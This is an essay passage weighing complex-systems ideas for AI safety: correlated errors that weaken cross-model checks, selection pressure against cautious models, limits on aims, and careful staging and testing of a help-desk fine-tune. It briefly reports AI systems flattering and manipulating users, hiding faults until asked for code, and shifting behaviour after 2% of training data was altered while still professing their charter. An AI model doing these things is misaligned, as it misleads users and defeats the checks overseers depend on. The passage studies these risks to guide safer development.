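Variety helps less if the models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one collection of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. In *Great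 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

Some of the agreement may come from the tests. If an answer key has a mistake, for instance, every good model will give the same "wrong" answer, and this would affect the most accurate models most.

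Agreement between two models is a weaker check when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, and a developer accepts an answer only when both give it. If their errors are independent and they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the developer accepts a wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the figure is 3%. The check still removes most of the first model's errors, but it lets through nine times as many as a developer who assumed independence would expect.

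Software engineers had already tried this remedy and found the same weakness. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write separate versions of one program and ran a million tests on them. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Engineers therefore had reasons both to recommend the remedy and to be cautious about it, without comparing software to ecosystems.

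The comparison does add an argument against diversity among models. Steinhardt acknowledged that models with diverse goals might produce worse goals for the whole population, and cited Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs variation, so a wide range of models gives competition more to select from. If companies keep whichever models earn or influence the most, cautious models may disappear even if no developer wants that. A developer could vary the training data and methods to reduce shared errors while still aiming for the same restraint in every model, but nobody has shown how well developers can vary models' errors without also varying their restraint.

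### Limits, loops and systems left unbuilt

Financial regulation limits how much risk a bank can take. Similarly, Steinhardt proposed training models to stop pursuing each of many different goals after a certain point, in the hope that they would learn to have limited aims in general. There seems to be no direct test of this proposal, but Baines and colleagues studied a related kind of generalisation. Their charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had previously read about them and 19% if it had not. Training models to limit their aims might generalise just as unevenly.

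Engineers use fuses and speed governors for the same purpose, and these work from outside the thing they limit. A developer can similarly cap an AI agent's spending or running time in the surrounding software, so that the cap doesn't depend on what the model has learned about limits.

Steinhardt's example of positive feedback is melting Arctic ice, which exposes darker water that absorbs more heat and melts more ice. In AI, he was most worried about loops that rapidly improve a model's abilities or shift its goals. The loop that researchers have measured best is model collapse, and keeping the original data was enough to keep it from running away. Steinhardt recognised that engineers have long designed amplifiers and engines to avoid runaway feedback.

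The recommendation to leave some systems unbuilt comes from synthetic biology, where researchers accept that certain engineered viruses are too dangerous to make, or at least that making them needs a strong justification. Experiments on networks can measure particular dangers, but people still have to judge how much danger is acceptable. Chemical engineers do consider leaving things unbuilt, although Steinhardt thought engineers rarely did. In 1978 the British engineer Trevor Kletz argued that the surest way to prevent a leak is not to keep the dangerous substance. O'Brien and colleagues apply this principle within a single model by keeping it from acquiring dangerous knowledge that an attacker could extract.

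### Spreading bets in safety research

Hendrycks and Woodside also used complex systems to argue that the AI safety community should support many lines of research. They reasoned that safety depends on several factors that multiply together, so neglecting any one would cancel the benefit of the rest. These factors include whether a technical method exists, what it costs, and whether the company building the most advanced AI has a culture that would use it. They thought the community had already made one bad bet by concentrating on reinforcement learning for too long while deep learning advanced. They didn't ask individual researchers to diversify, because people often do their best work by specialising.

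A commenter objected to the analogy with financial investment. Investors spread their money to reduce variance, accepting a lower average return in exchange. But someone trying to prevent a catastrophe wants to make it as unlikely as possible, and has no separate reason to reduce variance. On this view, the community should consider what each additional researcher would achieve in each field. The first few people in a new field may help one another so much that concentrating them is better, and some safety work may be useless until it is complete.

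The objection is right about variance, but diversification can also improve the average result. Suppose a community has ten researchers, and each adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success at the task they choose. If one task is to find a safety method and the other is to get companies to adopt it, both must succeed. Putting all ten researchers on the first task gives no chance of overall success, while putting five on each gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. If the tasks are instead two alternative methods and only one has to work, putting all ten on one method guarantees success, while splitting them evenly gives a 75% chance.

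Hendrycks and Woodside's advice is therefore strongest for lines of work that depend on one another. For competing methods, the best argument for diversifying is that trying several shows which ones deserve more effort, which is probably why the commenter agreed with it. A research manager could reach the same conclusions without knowing anything about complex systems.

### Planning a fine-tuning run

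A company fine-tuning a chat model on 10,000 past answers from its help desk would take many of the same steps whether its developers thought of the model as ordinary software or as a complex adaptive system. Either way, they would save the current version, test the new one on help-desk questions that were not in the training data, release it to a few customers first, and restore the old version if complaints rose.

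But the two developers would look for different surprises. The first would mostly test things close to the change, much as a programmer who edits the tax rules in a payroll program checks the payslips. The second would write a list of unrelated tests before training, on topics such as medical questions, dangerous requests and opinions about AI. The second developer would also ask some questions in unusual formats, because some of Betley and colleagues' models seemed well behaved until someone asked for answers as code. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of answers to one kind of question, the developer needs about 300 of those answers. A hundred kinds of question would need 30,000 answers, so another model would probably have to score them, and it might miss the same problems as the first model.

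The second developer would also worry more about small inconsistencies in the data. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 answers came from an employee who closed customers' requests quickly without solving their problems. Most of the other answers both solved the problem and closed the request, so they don't show which mattered. In a similar experiment by Baines and colleagues, 2% of the examples were enough to reverse the model's choice, although the artificial task about ships may exaggerate the effect. The altered model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Testing the help-desk model on cases where the quickest way to close a request leaves the problem unsolved would therefore be better than asking it whether it cares about solving problems.

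Someone who expects side effects has reason to train in stages, for example by pausing after 1,000 and 3,000 examples to run all the tests and save a copy of the model. If unrelated answers change between two stages, the developer knows roughly when the change began and which examples to inspect first. Someone who shares Belrose's confidence in quick correction might train on everything at once, test the result, and start again if something is wrong. This may be the better plan for a small run, because repeating the training can take less work than testing every stage. Stages are more useful when the run is long or when the model can take irreversible actions during training.

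After release, both developers would watch complaints and customer ratings. The second would be slower to trust a good average rating, because users seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update and Williams and colleagues' models manipulated only a small group of users. That developer would read conversations from different kinds of customers and repeat the broad tests after each later round of fine-tuning. Mixing some of the earlier safety examples into the help-desk data would also help preserve the model's refusals.

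If the company plans to publish the weights, either developer should finish the broad tests first, because the company can't replace copies that other people have downloaded.
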